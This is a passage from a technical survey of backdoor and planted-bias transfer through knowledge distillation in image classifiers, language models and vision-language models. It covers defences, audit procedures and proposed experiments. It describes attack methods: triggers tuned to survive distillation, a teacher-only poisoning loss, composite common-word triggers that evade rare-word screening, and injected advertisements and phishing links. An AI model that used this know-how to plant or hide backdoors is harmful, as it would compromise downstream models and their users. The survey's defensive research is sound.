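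Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that the original method leaves attack success too high. Their version also matches the relations between different kinds of attention map. In the best case they report, it reduced attack success by 94.85% compared with the original method.

In neural attention distillation the backdoored network is the student, so these results don't show that distilling from a backdoored teacher is safe. When Li and colleagues used the backdoored network to teach the fine-tuned copy instead, attack success fell only slightly. Even with the usual roles, a student that trains for too long can overfit to its partly cleaned teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping after a few epochs. Someone who distils a new, smaller model normally trains it for much longer and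 wants it to match the teacher closely.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, also use a clean teacher to repair a backdoored student. Their method, W2SDefense, is for users who adapt a large poisoned model to a new task with low-rank adaptation, which changes too few weights to erase the backdoor. The user first trains the teacher, a small model such as BERT, on clean labelled data. The user then trains the large model on the same data while also training it to match the teacher's logits and final internal activations.

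The table gives attack success rates in per cent on film reviews, averaged over Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. The ONION filter deletes words that make a sentence less fluent.

| Trigger | Low-rank adaptation alone | ONION | Pruning | W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 97.5 | 19.7 | 55.0 | 5.2 |
| Whole sentence | 91.1 | 88.3 | 63.5 | 10.2 |
| Sentence structure | 19.8 | 27.2 | 20.1 | 15.7 |

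The models kept 94% to 97% accuracy with W2SDefense. Ordinary errors alone would therefore put around 4% of reviews in the attacker's class, so little of the rare-string backdoor seems to remain. The sentence-structure backdoor is a poor test of the defence because it was already weak after low-rank adaptation.

W2SDefense is less useful to someone who wants a small model. If the clean BERT is accurate enough to teach the task, the user already has a small working classifier and doesn't need the poisoned model. Small models are much weaker at open-ended writing, so training the large model to match one might also reduce the large model's ability.

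### Screening the inputs

An ordinary backdoor usually has little chance of transferring if the user keeps the trigger out of the distillation data. A filter such as ONION can help when the trigger is a rare string, but it barely affected the whole-sentence trigger in the table above. Each word in a fluent sentence looks normal, so the filter has no obvious word to delete.

Clean inputs are harder to guarantee when the user has no data similar to the teacher's training data, because a generator of synthetic images can reproduce the trigger. Hong and colleagues designed a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), that makes the generator less likely to produce images that might contain the trigger.

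ABD shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers. The teacher's prediction on an ordinary image depends on many channels, so shuffling usually ruins it. A backdoor often depends on a few strong channels and can survive the shuffling. ABD therefore treats an image as suspicious if the shuffled and original teachers predict the same class. It then steers the generator away from such images or, if the images come from a fixed set, gives them less weight.

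When shuffling is not enough, ABD also trains the student against a trigger it may have learned already. For a student with weights $\theta$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(x_i)\,\|\,p_S(x_i+\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is one small change applied to all $n$ images. The inner search finds the change that most alters the student's predictions, and training makes the student ignore it. The search could find a universal adversarial perturbation instead of a planted trigger, but removing that would also help the user.

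Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with one of the generators, ABD lowered the students' average attack success from 48% to 10% and their accuracy from 78% to 72%. Three attacks still succeeded on more than 20% of images. Accuracy fell much more in one test with patches cut from a single picture, from 82.3% to 62.3%, while attack success fell from 100% to 21.8%. In another test, with a deeper teacher whose backdoor had hardly transferred, ABD raised attack success from 4.6% to 10.7%.

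All ten attacks predate ABD, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the shuffling might spread the backdoor over many channels.

### Altering the teacher's signal

Screening inputs cannot help if the student can learn the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities or internal features on clean inputs. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore alter the features before the student copies them. When they tested three backdoored image classifiers and a normal one on 100 random images, the backdoored classifiers' features varied more.

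RobustKD, a defence by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, adds a correction to the teacher's features and trains it to reduce their variance while the teacher's final layer still gives the right label. Without a defence, two attacks built to survive transfer succeeded on about 50% to 96% of triggered images in the students. The researchers report that RobustKD reduced attack success by 85% on average and still worked when the attacker adapted to it.

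Users may not be able to match those results. The published algorithm sets the strength of the correction by measuring accuracy and attack success, but measuring attack success requires the trigger, and the paper assumes that the defender has only clean images.

For language models, Fu and colleagues propose difference-gated distillation, which follows from their finding that an on-policy student learns from the difference between the teacher's triggered and clean probabilities. It has five steps:

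1. Ignore the common words in a prompt $x$ and treat the rare ones as possible triggers.
2. Replace a suspicious word with a synonym, using a language model to help find one, and check that the new prompt $x^R$ keeps the same meaning and task.
3. Let the student write a response to the original prompt.
4. At each position $k$ in that response, compute the teacher's next-token distribution twice, as $q_k$ for the original prompt and $q_k^R$ for the rewritten one.
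5. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, train the student on $q_k^R$. Otherwise, use $q_k$ as normal.

The method measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$s_k=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\|M_k)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k^R\|M_k),\qquad M_k=\tfrac12(q_k+q_k^R).$$

Suppose the teacher begins to comply with probability 0.90 when the trigger is present and 0.05 after the rewrite replaces it with a harmless synonym, and otherwise refuses. The divergence between these two distributions is about 0.43, far above the threshold of 0.0025 that Fu and colleagues chose, so the student would learn from the teacher's response to the synonym.

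The method was tested on Llama 3.2 3B with the trigger in 2% of prompts. Fine-mixing, one of the comparison methods, combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | False triggers (%) | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 15.8 | 73.3 |
| Difference-gated distillation | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| ONION | 30.8 | 21.7 | 9.2 |
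| Fine-mixing | 40.8 | 23.3 | 17.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0 | 31.7 | 23.3 |

Difference-gated distillation is twice as good as ONION on attack success, but the two are level on the conditional gap, given the reported spreads of 4 points for difference-gated distillation and 7 for ONION. The new method's advantage here is that the student gives fewer harmful answers without the trigger, which matters for safety but is a different benefit from blocking the backdoor.

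Lowering the threshold reduced the conditional gap but also lowered the student's score on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. At 0.02, the gap was 30.8 points and the score was 78.1%. At 0.0025, the gap was 10.0 points and the score was 71.3%. At zero, where the student always learns from the teacher's response to the rewritten prompt, the gap was only 2.5 points but the score fell to 55.7%. The rewrites probably altered some of the tasks as well as the trigger, because changing only the trigger should have lowered the score very little.

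Fu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0025 by comparing attack success and general ability at different values. A user who doesn't know the trigger could measure only general ability, and choosing on that basis favours a looser threshold, which weakens the defence.

The test also suits the defence unusually well, because the attack chose rare words that have natural synonyms, and the defence finds rare words and replaces them with synonyms. The defence has not been tested on a composite trigger made of common words, such as T-MTB, and its search for rare words would miss them. Even if the defence replaced one of them, the change in the model's output might be too small to detect. If one trigger word raised the probability of a refusal from 0.001 to 0.004, the divergence would be about 0.0005, a fifth of the threshold.

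### Repairing or probing the student

Fine-mixing, fine-pruning and clean fine-tuning, which try to remove a backdoor from a model's weights, left the widest conditional gaps in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. Clean fine-tuning also raised the rate of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger from 15.8% to 31.7%. A user who looked only at the fall in attack success would miss this loss of safety.

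A user needs some reason to suspect a student before repairing it. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses a second round of distillation to expose hidden preferences. The method requires the suspected model's probabilities and the clean model it came from, and someone who has just distilled a student has both.

The method freezes the clean model and adds a cartridge, a small set of trainable internal states that acts like extra text before every prompt. It then trains the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary prompts to make the clean model match the suspected model. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the models, so it mainly learns the strongest consistent difference. If that difference is a hidden preference, the clean model with the cartridge may express it openly.

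The suspected models in these tests each secretly preferred either owls or the soft drink Fanta. An automated auditor called Petri questioned each model in 30 sessions. It was told to look for preferences, but not which one. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which Petri identified the preference.

| Model and preference | Suspected model | With a cartridge | With low-rank adaptation | Full copy |
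|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, owls | 37 | 70 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2, Fanta | 33 | 100 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3, owls | 12 | 40 | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen3, Fanta | 8 | 47 | 7 | 3 |

For Fanta on Llama, all three kinds of copy learned the preference, but the larger ones seem to have also learned to conceal it. Among cartridge lengths from 4 to 64 tokens, the preference was strongest at 16.

These results may not carry over to backdoors. Talaei and colleagues planted each preference by distilling a model that had an instruction in its prompt, and a cartridge imitates exactly that kind of influence. They warn that a backdoor may change a model in many small ways that a cartridge cannot capture. A more basic problem is that a backdoored student may differ very little from the clean model on ordinary prompts, leaving the cartridge almost nothing to amplify.

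### An audit for a suspected trigger

If a user has a particular trigger in mind, a more direct audit is possible. Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, with control strings and several trigger positions, and training another student without the teacher. Evidence from other experiments adds a clean teacher's student and a judge that recognises paraphrases. Together these give the following procedure:

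- **Paired inputs.** Give the teacher, the distilled student and the student's original model the same prompts, with and without the trigger. This separates a change caused by distillation from a tendency the student already had.
- **Control strings.** Repeat the test with several similar strings in place of the trigger.
- **Trigger positions.** Test the trigger at the beginning, inside and at the end of the prompt, because a student can look clean at one position and not at another.
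- **A student with no teacher.** Train it on the same prompts, with the target response on the triggered ones.
- **A clean teacher's student.** Apply the trigger to this student as well, as a benign-model control.
- **A judge for meaning.** Count paraphrases of the target behaviour, and report exact matches separately.

An audit's conclusion can depend on its choice of controls. In one experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the trigger was a sentence about the regulatory climate. The Qwen teachers had a selectivity of 0.17 when the controls were sentences about other outside circumstances, such as the weather, but 0.93 when the controls were requests about the reply, such as to be concise. An audit that used only the requests as controls would have made the backdoor look very precise.

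Suppose a distilled student refuses 60% of triggered prompts, 12% of prompts with control strings and 3% of clean prompts. The same model before distillation, a student distilled from a clean teacher and a student trained without a teacher each refuse about 4% of triggered prompts. The first student has probably inherited a fairly selective backdoor. If the student trained without a teacher had refused 58% of triggered prompts, the triggered training examples alone could explain almost all of the result.

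Such an audit requires little computing for small models. Sumit and colleagues used 7,680 responses from each model. Their whole project took about 300 hours of computing on single graphics cards, including the training and discarded runs.

### When the trigger is unknown

These comparisons cannot find a trigger that the auditor never tries. Control strings may reveal a broad backdoor by accident, but a selective one is much harder to find. Distillation can make a backdoor more selective, as it did with the Llama students that refused far fewer prompts containing the wrong string than their teachers did.

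An auditor could try all 676 strings of two lower-case English letters. But a list of 10,000 words allows about 167 billion three-word composite triggers, even if word order doesn't matter. The auditor would also have to guess the target behaviour, because a judge that detects only refusals would miss answers in French.

The design of T-MTB suggests a shorter search. If each trigger word slightly shifts the model's probabilities on its own, an auditor could test the 10,000 words one at a time and look for those that make the same unusual behaviour more likely. The auditor would need access to the probabilities, because such small shifts would rarely change the generated text. The search would fail if the model responded only to the full combination of trigger words.

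## Other modalities and tasks

Beyond image classification and text-only chat, the best evidence comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in text. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, 2026) distilled backdoored vision-language teachers into clean students. The same two lead authors ran the on-policy experiments on text, so the two sets of results are not independent.

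### Vision-language models

The experiments used three model families, with two teacher-student pairs from each. The trigger was a faintly textured patch in the corner of an image, and the target behaviour was to refuse to describe the image or answer a question about it. During on-policy distillation, the students received only images, some with the patch, and questions. The training data contained no example refusals, so any backdoor had to come from the teacher's scores.

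The table gives results for describing photographs, averaged over three runs. Shares and attack success rates are percentages.

| Teacher and student | Training steps | No success up to this share of triggered images | Next share tested | Attack success | Share after that | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 7B | 400 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 10 | 99.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | 400 | 10 | 12.5 | 99.4 | 15 | 99.8 |
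| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | 400 | 5 | 7.5 | 66.5 | 10 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | 400 | 7.5 | 10 | 72.8 | 12.5 | 98.6 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 8B | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 34.7 | 5 | 97.5 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 2B | 100 | 2.5 | 5 | 72.0 | 7.5 | 85.0 |

The students refused at most 2% of clean images on average. Students that saw no patches during distillation refused none of the patched test images, so the patch doesn't cause refusals by itself.

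Some of these averages combine very different runs. The 66.5% for Qwen2.5-VL has a reported spread of 57.6 points, which is what three runs would give if two reached almost 100% and the third stayed at zero. Close to the threshold, a single run could make the backdoor appear to transfer completely or not at all.

The threshold also depends on how long the student trains. Each step used 16 images, so a 10% share over 400 steps is 640 triggered examples, while a 5% share over 100 steps is 80. The InternVL student therefore learned the backdoor from about as many triggered examples as some of the text students did. In one LLaVA experiment, attack success rose from zero at step 150 to about 90% at step 200, so an audit at step 150 would have missed the backdoor.

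Attack success rose more gradually under logit and sequence distillation. The slow start and later acceleration under reverse KL probably explain the sudden rise in the on-policy students. Training on fresh student responses speeds up the rise but isn't necessary for it. After 400 steps, attack success was 74.0% when the student kept generating new responses and 0.4% when it trained on a fixed set of its own early responses. After 800 steps, both were above 98%.

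When Fu and colleagues deleted every refusal from the students' training responses, attack success still ranged from 78% to almost 100% across the six pairs. But the same filtering greatly weakened transfer through logit and sequence distillation.

A common training shortcut had a larger effect on the backdoor's precision. To save computation, developers often compare the teacher and student on only the most likely tokens at each position. When the experiment used the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the student refused every image, triggered or clean. When it used the student's ten most likely tokens, the student refused 96.4% of triggered images and 0.9% of clean ones, but it needed a larger share of triggered images, 12.5% instead of 2.5%. Distilling a clean teacher with the same shortcut would show whether the shortcut alone makes students refuse.

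### Transfer without triggered images

In a further experiment, the attacker could change only the teacher. The trigger was a random texture blended faintly across the whole image. The teacher learned to keep answering normally on triggered images, but to give words that begin a refusal more probability than usual. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\tilde x,y_{\mathrm{clean}})+\lambda\max\big(0,\;p^*(\tilde x)-p_R(\tilde x)\big),$$

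where $\tilde x$ is the triggered input, $y_{\mathrm{clean}}$ a normal answer, $p_R$ the teacher's total probability for refusal words and $p^*$ the attacker's target for it, at most 0.2. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training enforces that target.

Although the distillation data contained no triggered images, the 3B Qwen student refused 73.0% of triggered images and 5.0% of clean ones. Ordinary photographs may contain fine textures that slightly raise the teacher's refusal probability, and the student may learn from these small increases, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear. INK and T-MTB rely on the same principle, using contrast and common words, respectively, instead of texture.

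They report no clean-teacher control for this trigger. A clean model would probably still describe a photograph with a faint overlay, so the control probably wouldn't account for most of the 73%, but nobody has measured it. They also report no results for other random textures. If natural texture carries the signal, the student may refuse many kinds of grainy image, so its selectivity could be low.

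Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4 increased attack success from 36.5% to 85.4%, but it also increased false triggers from 1.6% to 12.9%, which makes the backdoor easier to notice.

### Encoders, image generators and speech

CLIP-style encoders learn to give matching images and captions similar internal representations. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes how a small number of poisoned image-caption pairs can tie a trigger to a chosen concept in these encoders. No one appears to have published a test of distilling a backdoored CLIP encoder into a clean student.

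Speech recognition seems to be in the same position. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an audio backdoor that still works with background noise, but does not test distillation. Its trigger was optimised on a surrogate model, so the sound could mislead any speech recogniser, even one without the backdoor. A distillation test would need the benign-model control to rule this out.

Image generators seem untested too, although work on consistency models, which distil a generator into a faster one, may include a relevant experiment. The nearest result is for masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses distillation to remove a backdoor. A frozen copy of the poisoned model receives a prompt without the trigger, and a trainable copy learns to make the same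 predictions when the trigger is present. This method requires the user to have already identified the trigger, and it doesn't test whether a new student would inherit the backdoor.

### Do short answers transfer more easily?

In their text experiments, Fu and colleagues put the trigger in 2% of prompts and compared several target behaviours. One backdoor made the model label positive film reviews as negative, and its success rate exceeded 90% in all four teacher-student pairs. Another made the model write like a pirate and succeeded on 69% to 77% of triggered prompts. A third made it choose an owl from a list of animals.

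Short outputs may be easier to transfer, since a label is short and fixed while a style has to last through a whole answer. But the two behaviours were also scored differently. A simple rule counted any wrong label as a success and excluded replies with no clear label. For pirate style, a language model judged whether the voice was recognisable and sustained, so a single "matey" was not enough. A student that had partly learned each behaviour could therefore score well on labels and badly on style.

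The teachers' backdoors may also have differed in strength. All the teachers had an attack success rate of at least 85%, but a style teacher at 85% would have a weaker backdoor to pass on than a label teacher at 99%. Without separate teacher rates for each task, we can't calculate what share of the teacher's backdoor each student acquired.

Another possible cause is how likely the student was to show the behaviour before distillation. In the vision paper, Fu and colleagues estimate the amount of training needed for an on-policy backdoor to take hold as roughly

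$$\frac{1}{p_0\,(h-z_0)},\qquad z_0=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the student's initial probability of the target behaviour and $h$ is the log-odds towards which the teacher pushes it. Suppose the teacher pushes towards a probability of 0.90, so $h$ is about 2.2. If the student starts with a 0.05 probability of choosing the wrong label, the estimate is about 4 units of training. If it starts with a 0.0005 probability of sounding like a pirate, the estimate is about 204, some 50 times as much. The wrong label has a head start because the student is already choosing between only two words.

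Other experiments don't show that short, fixed outputs transfer better. T-MTB's French backdoor, which changed whole answers, transferred better than harmful compliance, and the students of Mansurov and colleagues learned to refuse in their own words but not to repeat the teacher's fixed sentence. Those students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own responses, and a low starting probability slows this kind of learning much less. The length of an output may matter less than whether an early word commits the model to the rest of it, as "Negative" does for a label and a French first word does for a French answer.

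### Planted bias that needs no trigger

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied biases that grow stronger from teacher to student. In their main targeted attack, they poisoned 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples by adding an advertisement for a fictitious company to a summary of a product review. The teacher was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and the student was a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the teacher's text. The teacher advertised the company in 69.4% of review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither advertised it in other tasks, and models trained without the poisoned examples never did.

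The 7.5-point increase is within the variation between runs, but other biases grew too. The table gives the percentage of relevant responses that showed each bias. For every bias except the advertisements, the students were Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters, so these biases also transferred between model families.

| Planted bias | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in review summaries | 69.4 | 76.9 |
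| Phishing links in review summaries | 82.8 | 92.2 |
| Children's poems always set in the United States | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Meat dishes in summaries of recipe reviews | 46.8 | 72.4 |
| Password code with too little randomness | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| Code that imports an unverified library | 58.0 | 77.0 |

These biases are not backdoors, because they need no trigger. The advertisements appeared only in review summaries, so the task itself could be called a trigger, but the behaviour isn't hidden in normal use. Anyone who uses the model for that task will see it in most responses.

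This also explains why the biases transferred easily through text. A user who distils the teacher on review summaries collects hundreds of advertisements. Matching the teacher's probabilities added at most 4 points, far less than it did for backdoors on clean prompts. The two code results are the only evidence here on code generation, and they don't show whether a hidden backdoor in a code model would transfer.

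The growth in bias from teacher to student is easiest to explain in an attack meant to affect every task. The teacher's 10,000 training examples included 50 advertisements, and it then advertised in 69.2% of its responses on the student's tasks. About 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training responses therefore contained an advertisement. The student, which had far more biased examples to learn from, advertised in 33.4% of responses on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 5.6% for the teacher.

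### Reasoning, long conversations and larger models

None of the studies discussed so far tests whether a backdoor transfers when a user distils a teacher's written-out reasoning, or whether a trigger still works many messages later in a conversation. They also don't cover long documents, text embedding and retrieval, or distillation from a backdoored tool-using agent into a clean one. Other studies may have tested these cases. De Muri and colleagues distilled on real conversations and mathematics, but tested the students only on single requests. The SilentCall experiments backdoored a tool-using agent, but by direct fine-tuning, not distillation.

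Results from single prompts may not hold for written-out reasoning or long conversations. Written-out reasoning contains many more tokens than a short answer, so a slight bias in the teacher has more chances to appear. The reasoning might also mention the trigger, which would help a user find it. In a long conversation, the student may have to respond to a trigger far from the current question after training only on short prompts.

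The largest language models tested were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and its 8-billion-parameter student. Attacks that forced a label had success rates above 90% in that pair too. The largest vision-language pair had 13 and 7 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues say they have not verified their findings on larger models.

In the vision experiments, the backdoor needed a larger share of triggered images to transfer when the teacher was bigger than the student than when they were equal in size. This held in all three families. The size difference may explain this, but the equal-sized students also started as copies of the teacher's original model, which may have made the teacher easier to imitate.

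### Experiments that would answer the open questions

A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so researchers could use one to test directly whether a finely tuned image trigger transfers better than a word. They could train three teachers from the same model to answer in French, each after a different trigger: a plain patch, an optimised faint pattern or a word in the question. The teachers should have nearly equal conditional gaps, and their students should train on the same image-question pairs with no triggers. Researchers would also have to test a clean teacher's student on all three triggers. The "weak trigger" limit that Wang and Zhao set for images would help to exclude patterns that mislead any model.

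The same model could test a composite trigger made of one image pattern and one word. If $r$ is the rate of French answers, the effect specific to the combination is

$$r_{\text{both}}-r_{\text{image}}-r_{\text{word}}+r_{\text{neither}}.$$

If the hypothetical attack success rates were 60% with both halves of the trigger, 8% and 5% with each half alone, and 2% with neither, the interaction effect would be 49 points (60 − 8 − 5 + 2). The distillation data should contain each half separately but never both together, to test whether a student can combine clues from two modalities. The controls would be a student distilled from a clean teacher and a set of patterns and words similar to those in the trigger.

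One could test whether natural texture carries a backdoor by sorting clean photographs by texture, then distilling one student on the smoother half and another on the more textured half. If texture does carry the backdoor, the student trained on the more textured half should acquire a stronger one. Each half also needs a student distilled from a clean teacher, because texture might affect how well a model describes images in general. Six other random textures could serve the same purpose as the control strings used by Sumit and colleagues.

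Answering the question about short outputs requires targets that vary in length and in how freely they can be worded: a fixed word, a fixed paragraph, a short refusal in any words and a long answer in a particular style. The trigger, the teachers' conditional gaps and the judge's standard should be the same for all four. Measuring each target's probability in the student before distillation would test the head-start explanation. If that explanation is correct, the targets should differ less when the student learns by forward KL on the teacher's responses than when it learns on-policy.

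To test the effect of teacher size, researchers could distil the same 8-billion-parameter student from teachers of 8, 32 and more than 100 billion parameters in the same family. They should keep the number of triggered prompts fixed and include a clean teacher of each size as a control. They should also repeat the experiment several times at each size and continue each run until attack success levels off. Otherwise, a larger teacher could look safer only because its student had not yet reached the threshold.

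An experiment could test whether a teacher's reasoning transfers a backdoor by training three students on responses to the same clean prompts. The first would train on the backdoored teacher's final answers, the second on its reasoning and answers, and the third on a clean teacher's reasoning and answers. If only the second acquires the backdoor, the reasoning must carry information that the answers lack. Repeating the test with the trigger placed one, five and twenty messages before the final request would also measure how far back in a conversation the trigger still works.
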